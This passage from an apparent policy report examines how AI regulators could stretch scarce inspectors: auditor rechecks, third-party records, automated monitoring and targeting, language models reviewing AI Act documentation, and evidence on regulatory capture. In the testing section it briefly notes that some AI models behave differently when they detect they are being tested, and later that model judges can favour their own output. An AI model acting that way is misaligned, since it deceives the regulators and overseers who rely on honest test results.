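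In 2019, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft. It began to hand some of this work back in September 2025, and expected this to free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly (FAA, 2025). Boeing and the agency issued certificates in alternate weeks, and after eight months their findings on production quality were comparable. The agency returned the task to Boeing in full in July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

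An AI authority could use the same method, assessing some products itself and comparing its results with the auditors'. The comparison would be more convincing if auditors didn't know which products the authority would also assess. But the final certificates for Boeing's aircraft mainly concern how Boeing built each one, and the MAX crashes came from a design fault. The FAA kept much more of the work of approving the design for the 737 MAX-7, which it approved in August 2026. It performed or directly reviewed significant work in new, complex or safety-critical areas.

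### What AI companies face now

Providers will assess most high-risk AI systems in the EU themselves. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. When the AI Act requires a notified body, the provider may generally choose it and pays its fees, as PIP did. For biometric systems that police or migration authorities will use, the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

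A country cannot designate notified bodies for AI until it has a notifying authority to vet them. In June 2026 Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands had only proposed theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that the lack of authorities has held up bodies that want to assess medical AI. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to keep a public list of designated bodies. The list for AI was probably still short at the end of 2026 because so many countries were late. The delay does little harm yet, since the requirements for AI in regulated products start in August 2028, but a shortage of notified bodies then would keep products off the market.

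The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to let independent evaluators test those models, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and offered developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits.

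Private standards are further along. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify it. People can learn little from such a certificate about whether a particular hiring tool is fair, just as they could learn little about PIP's gel from the approval of its quality system. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026. It works on standards for auditing the leading developers but doesn't plan to carry out the audits.

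Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a much larger private role in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Covered AI companies would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators. Competition among the regulators should push them to develop better and cheaper tests, and the government would only have to supervise the regulators.

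If companies choose their own private regulator, the most lenient one may attract the most clients unless the government can measure results well enough to revoke its licence. Unfair rankings of applicants are harder to count than car crashes, because the applicants never see how they were ranked. Assigning regulators at random would remove the reward for leniency, but also most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. A government could restore some of that competition by giving more work to the regulators whose findings hold up best in rechecks, much as Gujarat's scheme paid auditors more for accuracy.

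| Arrangement | Who picks the checker? | Who pays? | Who rechecks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU self-assessment | The provider uses its own staff | Provider | Market surveillance authority, if it inspects |
| EU notified body | Usually the provider | Provider | Notifying authority monitors the body; market surveillance authority may inspect the product |
| New York hiring audits | Employer | Employer | The city, rarely |
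| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Company | Company | Accreditation body |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Usually the developer | AI Office |
| Regulatory markets | Company, from a licensed list | Company | Government |
| Gujarat's new rules | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings |

All of the AI arrangements generally let companies choose who checks them. Lawmakers could change that at little public cost, because companies could pay the same fees into a common fund.

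### How many public staff would still be needed?

Suppose private auditors carry out 10,000 AI audits a year and an authority repeats 5% of them, spending 100 hours on each. The 500 rechecks take 50,000 hours, or about 31 full-time equivalents at 1,600 hours a year. If staff spend only half their time on inspections, as in the earlier example, the authority needs about 63 people. If it carried out all 10,000 audits itself, also at 100 hours each, it would need 625 full-time equivalents, or 1,250 people on the same assumption. At Gujarat's recheck rate of 20%, it would need 125 full-time equivalents for rechecks.

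Rechecking 5% of audits is much more likely to expose a careless or dishonest firm than one with occasional lapses. If 100 audit firms do 100 audits each, the authority repeats five per firm. If 29% of a firm's reports are false, which was the share of false readings in Gujarat, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the five rechecks exposes the firm, assuming a recheck always detects a false report. If 5% are false, the chance is only 23%. The authority could improve on this by rechecking more audits from firms that almost never fail a client.

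Even a small chance of exposure can deter an audit firm from writing a false report, because the firm could lose all its clients at once. Suppose a firm has 100 clients, each bringing in €10,000 in profit a year, and a false report keeps one who would otherwise leave. With a 5% chance of a recheck and a 60% chance that the recheck finds the problem, the firm has a 3% chance of exposure. If exposure costs it a year's profit from all 100 clients, or €1 million, the expected loss is €30,000, three times the gain. But this deterrent depends on the authority being willing to withdraw the firm's licence. It might hesitate if four firms did most of the audits, because banning one would leave thousands of companies without an auditor.

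Auditors also create work for the authority. If they find violations in 15% of 10,000 audits and each case takes 20 hours to pursue, the follow-up takes another 30,000 hours, or 19 full-time equivalents. Gujarat's regulator gave most audits only a formal review because it didn't trust them, and even a truthful report has little effect when it is handled that way.

The supply of specialists may be a tighter limit than the public budget. If each private audit takes 200 hours, 10,000 audits would need 1,250 full-time auditors. Audit firms would recruit from the same pool as the authorities and could outbid them, so a rapid expansion of private auditing could leave the state short of inspectors for rechecks.

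### What employers and banks did for Danish tax

PIP's authorised gel supplier knew how much gel it had sold to the company. The IRS matches tax returns against records of this kind, and a Danish experiment shows how much difference these records make. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Henrik Kleven and co-authors (2011) worked with Denmark's tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest.

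People evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that employers, banks and others had already reported, but on roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. The researchers also arranged for the tax authority to send some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters made people declare more of their self-reported income but had no effect on the income others had reported, where people had hidden almost nothing.

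Danes evaded little tax overall because third parties such as employers reported about 95% of their income, and a taxpayer who contradicts an employer's report is very likely to get caught. The tax authority's inspection capacity hardly matters for that income.

Companies checked against outside information can still cheat on figures it doesn't cover. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied firms in Ecuador that had reported less revenue than their customers' records showed. When the tax authority notified the firms of the discrepancy, those that corrected their returns declared more revenue but also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar. Outside information works best when it covers everything that matters to the result.

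### An equivalent for AI

Several kinds of company already hold records that could confirm or contradict what an AI provider or deployer tells an inspector.

| Who holds the records | What they could show | What they would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | How much computing power a customer bought, and when | What the customer trained or how well it tested it |
| Model provider | Which customers use its model, how much and in which version | Whether the customer's product is fair |
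| Seller of a finished AI tool | Which employers use it and with which settings | How managers treat the results |

EU and New York law both use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which AI models face stricter duties. A developer's cloud bills could reveal that it had reported far too low a figure. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind that reporting duty a year later.

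Reports from model providers would help most with finding companies. Suppose four model providers report 65 customers that build hiring tools, and only 40 of them appear in the EU's register. The authority could then write to the other 25. If the law required employers to declare that they use these tools, the authority could also find deployers by comparing those declarations with the sellers' customer lists. If there were 30,000 deployers and 2% of them had mismatches, it would have 600 cases to check. At five hours each, these would take 3,000 hours, or about a year's work for two full-time staff.

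But inspectors can't identify a violation from a log as easily as tax officials can read a wage from a record. A log may show that a tool rejected 400 applicants, though someone still has to judge whether the rejections were unfair. Outside records can establish that a system exists, when its provider changed it, and perhaps whether the tests the provider described took place. Inspectors could then spend more of their time judging the tests.

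The reporting party also needs a reason to be truthful. An employer that deducts wages from its taxable profit has a reason to report them, while a model provider gains nothing by exposing a valuable customer. The authority would have to check some reports and penalise false ones.

The largest drawback of requiring full logs is the risk to privacy. Full logs from a hiring tool contain people's job histories and sometimes details of their health or family. A central store of such logs from 5,000 employers would attract thieves, and other parts of government might want to use it. Logs can also reveal how a business customer's product works, because they include the instructions the customer gives the model. Some model providers promise business customers not to store their data, and a duty to keep full logs would end that protection.

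An authority could avoid much of this by collecting only the customer's name, the declared purpose, the model version and the monthly volume of use. That information is enough to find an unregistered hiring tool, though not to test one. The contents would stay with the company that holds them until an inspector gave reasons for needing them. Even limited reporting might push some companies towards models they can download and run on their own computers, where no model provider or cloud company sees the use.

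Some of the most important systems may have no outside record. The AI Office supervises many systems because one company made both the system and its model. Google, for example, can develop a model, build a product on it and run both in its own data centres, so no separate cloud company or model provider could contradict its account.

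## Do automated supervisory tools change the arithmetic?

A small inspectorate could not keep up with customer lists, usage logs and auditors' reports if it had to read them by hand, but software can go through them much faster. Regulators use software to measure what companies do between visits, choose whom to inspect, review documents and test products. Good evidence from pollution and workplace safety regulation shows that automated measurement and targeting help. Document review and testing are closer to an AI inspector's daily work, but the research on them consists mostly of small trials and invented cases.

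### Measuring every day

Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of US monitors for particulate pollution sampled the air only once every six days, on a schedule the EPA published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings to compare pollution near these monitors on sampling days and other days. It was 1.6% lower on sampling days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and there was no gap at sites that measured every day.

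Local governments may have contributed to the gap. The EPA penalises whole counties for dirty air, and on sampling days cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. Daily sampling would have removed the opportunity to time warnings this way fairly cheaply. The EPA estimated in 1993 that it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day.

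Automatic measurement can also expose false reports. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the pollution that Chinese cities reported just before and after they switched to automatic monitors. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of airborne dust and soot, rose by 35% immediately and stayed at the higher level. Changing monitors does not make the air dirtier, so the increase mostly reflects earlier under-reporting. In a working paper, Greenstone and colleagues (2020) found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in more polluted ones.

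The new monitors did not end the cheating. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it selected and paid. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then began giving other public contracts to the firm running their stations. The chance of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed one, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings did not change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in those cities the contracts cancelled out at least 65% of any improvement from the reform.

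Operators can also switch a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters of them with shutdowns that looked strategic in 14 metropolitan areas.

The AI equivalent of a pollution monitor is a data feed. The seller of a hiring tool could report each month the screening pass rates for men and women at each of its 5,000 customers. That makes 60,000 reports a year, and a simple program could flag every employer whose impact ratio fell below 0.8. The feed would also cover software updates made between inspections.

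Companies already run such checks on themselves. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes an advice chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day. Its owner audited it by hand every quarter. Automated checks found all eight problems that the manual audit had confirmed. In one, three rebuilds of the chatbot's document collection over six weeks had raised the share of made-up answers from 3.2% to 7.1%, and nobody had reassessed the risk. The software caught the first rebuild, which a quarterly audit could have missed for months. But one chatbot with eight known problems is too little evidence to show how often such checks raise false alarms.

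An authority that relied on a company's feed would also face the Chinese government's problem, because whoever runs the monitor can influence the reading. Zou and Fisman and colleagues could detect manipulation because they also had satellite measurements, which the cities did not control. An AI authority would also need independent measurements. For a hiring tool, it could periodically submit its own test applications and compare the results with the feed.

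### Choosing targets

Machine-learning software can give every site a risk score based on which features went together with violations in past inspections. *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (Hino, Benami and Brooks, 2018) applies this method to water pollution in the United States, where regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities and inspect fewer than 10% of them a year. If inspectors went to the sites with the highest scores, they could find over seven times as many violations as they do now. According to Stanford University's *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018), that figure fell to about double once the researchers allowed for constraints that real agencies face. An AI authority will have constraints of its own, so the lower figure is the better guide to what it could gain.

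Inspecting the workplaces with the worst injury records does not always prevent the most injuries. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel explain their 2023 study of OSHA's inspection lottery. They now estimate that an inspection reduces injuries by 9%, compared with 4% in the funder's earlier summary. OSHA tends to visit workplaces with bad injury records, but a bad record may reflect an unlucky year, and some dangerous workplaces change little after a visit. The researchers therefore predicted how many injuries each workplace would soon have and how many an inspection would prevent.

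OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. This is useful for other regulators because an agency can predict injuries from ordinary records, but it needs something like OSHA's random selection of workplaces to learn how many injuries a visit prevents.

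These gains come from simulations. The E&E Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, tested a model in the field because EPA officials did not trust its results on past data. Inspectors visited some hazardous waste sites picked by the model and others picked by the EPA. They found violations 82% more often at the model's sites, at no extra cost, and the EPA then adopted the model nationwide. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, the paper on the experiment, gives the gain as 79%. The researchers had used the EPA's records, which covered about 2% of all sites, to predict a gain of only 46%. The model did better than predicted, but the error shows how poorly past inspections can predict results at sites nobody has visited.

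Better targeting did not end the shortage of inspectors. Borst (2026) reports in *Watchdog* that the EPA's inspector general found inspections of large hazardous waste producers fell 20% short of their quota between 2020 and 2024. An agency that makes 20% fewer visits but finds violations 79% more often per visit would still find 43% more violations. However, the software does not help people who live near a site that no inspector visits.

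Inspectors also have to use the predictions. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed trial that would give EPA air pollution inspectors access to risk scores in stages and measure whether the inspectors change their plans. The researchers estimate that the scores could almost double the detection rate, but the trial has no results yet.

An AI authority will start without the nearly two decades of records used to train the hazardous waste model. It could begin with a simple score based on expert judgement and test it by copying the EPA's contest. If it carried out 200 inspections a year, it could let staff choose 100 of the targets and use the score to select the other 100. If inspectors found 20 violations among the targets chosen by staff and 36 among those selected by score, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Small national authorities would have to pool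 their results for this test, as they would for random inspections.

Software can also find targets that appear in no register. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes SAFE, a Danish tool that searches the web in 16 European countries for dangerous products by recognising their pictures and descriptions. A similar program could look for products advertised as CV screeners and compare them with the EU's database of high-risk systems. It would miss screeners that employers build for themselves.

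The US Securities and Exchange Commission also uses machine learning to pick out suspicious filings and possible insider trading, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024). The commission has a great advantage over an AI authority because companies must file their accounts and brokers must report trades, so its software has complete records to search.

### Reading the documents

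The FDA (2026) reports that it reviewed nearly 75 million import lines, the individual product entries in shipments, and carried out more than 17,000 inspections in fiscal year 2025. At one minute per line, reading the entries alone would occupy about 780 full-time staff, so the agency has long used software to screen them.

The FDA now also has a language model called Elsa, which summarises documents and drafts reports. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that in December 2025 the agency announced plans to use AI agents in product reviews and inspections. The number of AI uses it reports grew by 148% between 2024 and 2025. Its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have since left, and a former FDA official told Bilodeau that it was unclear who was leading the work.

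Pharmaceutical Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities*, a column by the consultant David Elder, describes how Elsa can help on an inspection. An investigator loads a company's records of complaints, production faults and product changes, and asks Elsa to compare them with the FDA's own data on injuries and recalls. Elder thinks an experienced investigator can assess a single record about as quickly without Elsa. Elsa's advantage is in finding connections across thousands of records, though each is only a lead that someone has to investigate.

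*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of AI Act document review. It uses 120 extracts, produced for the test, from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems, including hiring and credit tools. Three legal experts and then ten language models scored each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 extracts. Its agreement with the experts was 0.863 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

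The experts agreed less well with each other, at 0.651 on a similar scale. This doesn't show that the model assesses the law better than an expert, because the median of three opinions is steadier than any single one. But the experts' disagreement does limit what any tool can achieve, since software cannot settle a question on which lawyers differ so widely. For one credit-scoring system, they gave scores of 1, 5 and 5.

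Some models were much too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54% of the extracts above the experts' median and only 2% below it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less lenient, but its scores matched the experts' less well overall. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

A more capable model would not remove the main weakness of document review, which is that the documents may not describe the system accurately. A small, cheap language model wrote all 120 extracts about systems that did not exist, and the experts' median rating of their plausibility was 4 out of 5. A company could just as easily produce convincing documentation for a system that works quite differently, and a tool that compares the text with the law would pass it.

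Models also make mistakes about the law itself. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested assistants on 110 expert-written questions about the AI Act. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with access to the Act's text or the web, answered 85% to 89% fully correctly. Only two of the five specialised assistants tested scored higher overall. The researchers work for a consultancy that sells regulatory services, but they have published their questions and code.

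An inspection can depend on many questions like those in the test. If it depends on ten and errors are independent, an assistant with 89% accuracy has a 31% chance of getting them all right. With 99% accuracy, the chance would be 90%. The test questions also follow the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the July amendment, so an assistant could score perfectly and still give an inspector the wrong deadline.

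It can be difficult to decide from documents alone whether a system is high-risk. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) evaluates a program that reads a system's documentation and drafts the requirements that apply. Five experts agreed with the program that a hiring tool was high-risk. The program also classified a second system as high-risk, but only three of the experts agreed. One considered the system prohibited, and another could not tell.

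Simpler tools may still save inspectors some work by helping companies comply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 free online checkers. Most were questionnaires, and one was the European Commission's own. The study found them useful only for early orientation and warned of a false sense of compliance. One checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. No inspectorate could advise companies on that scale, so a better checker could prevent many accidental violations at almost no cost per visitor.

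### Testing the systems

An inspector can test many AI systems remotely, thousands of times in a day. In the earlier paired test, a hiring tool ranked the foreign-sounding name lower in 6% of pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is almost five percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. With 10,000 pairs, the margin is about half a point. Software can write the applications, submit them and compare the rankings. A person still has to decide what to vary, check that the invented applicants resemble real ones and judge whether 6% is acceptable.

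Testing software already exists. Britain's AI Security Institute offers Inspect, a free program for running large sets of tests on models, and in 2025 the European Commission invited bids for work worth about €9 million to help test general-purpose models. Tao and colleagues describe COMPL-AI, a university tool that turns a model's results on standard tests into scores for the principles behind the AI Act. These scores are easy to produce but mean little legally until someone shows that the tests measure what the Act requires.

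The biggest saving in time may come from automating repeat tests. The 53-person authority in the earlier example has 42,400 hours a year for inspections. If each 200-hour inspection goes out of date after six months, the authority can keep its reviews of only 106 systems current. If it instead inspects each system fully every two years, with a ten-hour automated retest every six months in between, it can cover about 369. The retest would catch a fault that returned in an update, but only if the original test looked for it.

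Some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. An authority would also need to compare its test results with records of real use, so testing would take more time and require access to customers' data.

### The hours that software does not save

Suppose software takes over 70% of the work of an inspection at no cost. A 200-hour inspection then needs 60 hours of human work, and the same staff can complete at most 3.3 times as many. In general, if a share *s* of the hours disappears, throughput can rise by a factor of at most:

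1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 0.7, this is 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3. Making the software faster changes nothing, because the remaining 60 hours are human.

The next table applies the formula to the 53-person authority. Its last column shows how long the one-time gain would last before coverage fell back to its original 10.6% if, as assumed earlier, the number of AI systems doubled every year while staff grew by 10%.

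| Share of hours automated | Human hours per inspection | Inspections a year | Years until the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 212 | – |
| 50% | 100 | 424 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 60 | 707 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 20 | 2,120 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 10 | 4,240 | 5.0 |

Automating 70% of the hours in an inspection would be a remarkable success, but the gain would keep pace with deployment for two years. Each further percentage point would raise throughput by more, and going from 90% to 95% would double it. But the last hours are the hardest to automate, because they include hearing the company's side, deciding whether a level of accuracy is "appropriate" and defending the decision in court.

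Someone must also check the software's work. If inspectors spend 20 hours confirming what it found, the total rises from 60 hours to 80 and the gain drops from 3.3 times to 2.5. They could save some of that time by checking only a sample, but they would first have to know how often the software is wrong.

### 9,250 alarms

Screening lets an authority look at every system briefly, but it also creates work. For example, a national authority might screen 100,000 systems, 5% of which violate the law, using a tool that catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant systems.

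Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 AI systems violate the rules, and a screening tool catches 4,500 of them. It also flags 5% of the 95,000 compliant systems, which adds 4,750 false alarms. The tool classifies about 95% of systems correctly, but more than half of its alarms are false because compliant systems are much more common. If an inspector needs 40 hours to resolve each of the 9,250 alarms, the work takes 370,000 hours, or a year's work for about 231 full-time inspectors at 1,600 hours each. If staff spend only half their time on inspections, the authority needs about 463 people.

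| Change in assumptions | True alarms | False alarms | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 4,750 | 231 |
| Tool catches 60% of violators | 3,000 | 4,750 | 194 |
| Tool wrongly flags 1% of compliant systems | 4,500 | 950 | 136 |
| Only 1% of systems violate the law | 900 | 4,950 | 146 |

The tool is still very useful. To find 4,500 violators through random checks, inspectors would have to check about 90,000 systems, which would take 2,250 full-time equivalents. The 53-person authority could resolve only 1,060 alarms a year, but about 516 of those would be real violations, compared with 53 from the same number of random checks.

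The authority would then have more than 8,000 flagged systems that nobody had examined. If one of them later harmed people, the press and the courts would ask why the authority had ignored its own warning. It could reduce this backlog by having the tool flag only the most suspicious systems, but then it would miss more violators.

Running a second tool on the flagged systems could also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first tool's, it would leave 4,050 true alarms and about 240 false ones, and the work would fall to 107 full-time equivalents. But two language models that read the same misleading document will often make the same mistake, so a paired test of the product would be a better second check than another reading of its paperwork.

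### Whom the errors fall on

An automated selection rule can treat groups very differently even if group membership is not one of its inputs. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Hadi Elzayn and co-authors, 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. Most of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers.

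Black taxpayers were audited more often largely because of what the IRS had set its selection system to find. In the researchers' simulations, choosing the claimants who had underpaid the most tax did not lead to more audits of Black taxpayers. Their audits tended to increase when the selection aimed to avoid audits that found nothing, concentrated on wrongly claimed credits, or limited the number of complicated audits, which take more staff time.

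An AI authority could make a similar mistake by judging its inspection-targeting software by the share of inspections that find a violation. Missing paperwork at a small provider is easy to prove, while proving that a large company's credit model is unfair may take months and fail. Software that maximised this share would therefore select the small provider. The authority could instead weight each violation by the number of people it affects and regularly check which kinds of company the software selects.

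Companies can learn the rule too. Hino and her co-authors warned that polluters might alter their self-reported data, or relax their standards once they knew they were unlikely to be inspected. This was another reason they recommended choosing some facilities at random.

Due process limits how far an authority can act on a score. A flag that is wrong half the time may justify a closer look but not a fine, and a company can only defend itself if the authority gives reasons the company can answer. Karanicolas warns that leaving the final decision to a person is not enough, because human review is not always meaningful. An official with thousands of flags to review has a strong incentive to accept what the software suggests. An authority could measure this by adding systems it knows to be compliant to the flagged cases and counting how often reviewers clear them.

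Appeals also take time. If only 1% of the 4,500 true alarms led to a court case, and each case took 500 hours, the authority would need another 14 full-time equivalents.

### Cheaper models on both sides

The price of the software is unlikely to be the main obstacle for long. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, was falling about 13-fold a year. If screening cost €100 per system and its price fell at that rate, the authority would pay €10 million to screen 100,000 systems this year and about €770,000 next year. But 231 people would still cost around €29 million at the average cost of the Commission's contract staff for supervising online platforms. A 92% fall in the price of screening would cut the total bill by less than a quarter.

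More capable AI agents could make a bigger difference by doing part of the follow-up. Agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If they gathered the evidence on each alarm and reduced the human work from 40 hours to 10, the authority would need 58 full-time equivalents instead of 231. This is the strongest reason to think the limit of 3.3 could prove too low, since the share of the work that software can do is growing. An authority should still measure the saving on real cases before it budgets for fewer inspectors.

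Companies can buy the same agents, and most can do so faster than a public body bound by procurement rules. A firm that used to update its hiring tool twice a year may start updating it every week. Providers can also use language models to write longer documentation and objections. If both sides become three times as productive, the authority completes three times as many inspections but has three times as many systems to inspect, so its coverage rate stays the same.

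Authorities may also depend on the companies they supervise for these tools. The best model in the AIReg-Bench study was Google's, and the general-purpose model that did well on the AI Act questions was OpenAI's. The AI Office supervises both companies. If the Office used their models over the internet, a developer might learn from the queries which companies were under investigation, or change the model during a case. Virgolin and colleagues also cite research showing that language models acting as judges can favour their own output, which would matter if a model assessed its developer's documents.

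An authority can reduce these risks by downloading a model and running it on its own computers, where no developer can see the queries or change the version. The best downloadable models are some months behind the leading ones, which matters little for sorting complaints but more for testing an advanced system. For the most sensitive cases, the authority could have models from two competing developers review the same file and send every disagreement to a person.

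## Does industry influence weaken inspection?

An authority with enough inspectors and good software may still fail to act against companies that break the law. Its inspectors may treat a large company leniently, or its managers may drop a case against it. Economists call this regulatory capture when the industry has steered the regulator's decisions towards its own interests and away from the public's.

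Staffing figures don't reveal capture. In the earlier example, a violator had a 6.4% chance of getting caught each year. If managers quietly drop half of those cases, the authority's headcount and coverage rate stay the same, but the chance of punishment falls to 3.2%, as it would if the authority lost half its inspectors.

### Stigler's theory and the burden of proof

*The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler, argues that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. An industry can use the state to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes or fix prices. One of Stigler's examples is the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000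 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the 48 states, limits tended to be looser where farmers owned more trucks and where trains ran longer distances, because trucks were less of a threat to railways on long routes.

Companies win such contests because they are few and each has a lot at stake, so they can organise. Each member of the public loses only a little, and so has no reason to follow the details. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). The argument fits AI well, since a dozen large developers can coordinate far more easily than millions of job applicants who don't know that software ranked them.

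Another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming as the theory's first weakness, because Stigler presented capture as the norm. Capture is also easy to allege, since it could explain almost any lenient decision. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore argued that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to cause this shift. A claim that capture explains New York's weak reviews of hiring audits would fail this test. The city missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found, but nobody has shown that employers contributed to this.

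### How influence reaches an inspector

| Channel | How it could weaken an AI inspection |
|---|---|
| Jobs | An inspector who hopes to work for a developer avoids angering it |
| Information | The developer decides which tests and documents the inspector sees |
| Shared outlook | Inspectors come to share the developer's view of which risks are serious |
| Budgets | The authority avoids conflict with companies, or their political allies, who can affect its income |

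The movement of staff between a regulator and its industry, known as the revolving door, can influence regulators' decisions without any deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that officials can see how companies have treated their former colleagues. Officials may then expect similar treatment without anyone promising it, and this is harder to expose than bribery because there is no agreement for a whistleblower to reveal.

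Regulators' reliance on industry for information may matter more in AI than in most fields. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who in AI mostly work for the dominant companies. Their advice may be correct and still leave out whatever would hurt the adviser. The FAA had this problem with Boeing, which decided what to flag about the 737 MAX.

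### Two examiners at the same bank

The best evidence on inspection comes from American banks. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks on a set schedule, usually every 12 or 18 months. Whose turn it is doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so a consistent difference between state and federal ratings of the same bank must come from the examiners. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared these ratings, which run from 1 (best) to 5, for 1996 to 2010.

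Federal and state examiners applied the same rules, but federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that left a bank with a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly undid the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal examination, which suggests they knew which examiner was stricter.

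State leniency seems to have done harm. States with a wider gap had more bank failures, and a bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was 40% more likely to end up in severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues caution that these patterns don't prove that leniency caused the failures or distress.

Local unemployment explained more of the state examiners' leniency than any other factor tested. When it rose by one standard deviation, the gap between state and federal ratings widened by about half, probably because state examiners wanted to protect local jobs and lending. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

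The study found no support for the revolving door as a cause. States whose examiners more often left for financial companies were stricter, perhaps because they had hired better people. The evidence on budgets is ambiguous. State supervisors charge banks according to size, and they were about 30% more lenient towards a bank one standard deviation larger than average. But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch regulators, any of which could also explain the leniency.

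National AI authorities in the EU may face the same temptation as the state examiners. An authority could hesitate to ban the main product of a local company that employs hundreds of people, especially in a recession. The AI Act partly guards against this, because other countries' authorities can examine the same product in their own markets.

### Patent examiners and their next employers

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners favoured their future employers. Many examiners leave the patent office after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. The office assigns applications almost at random within each specialised team, so examiners can't choose the easy ones. With records of more than a million applications, the researchers could compare how an examiner treated the firm that later hired them with how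 that examiner treated other firms.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. An examiner who normally grants 60 applications out of 100 would grant about 68 to 71 to the future employer. Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postcode as the future employer, where they might also have hoped to work. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

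An examiner might instead have favoured a firm for an innocent reason and later joined it because of that connection. To test this, the researchers looked at where examiners had studied, since people often return to that area. Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old university, while those who stayed did not. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality.

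### Lawyers who became tougher

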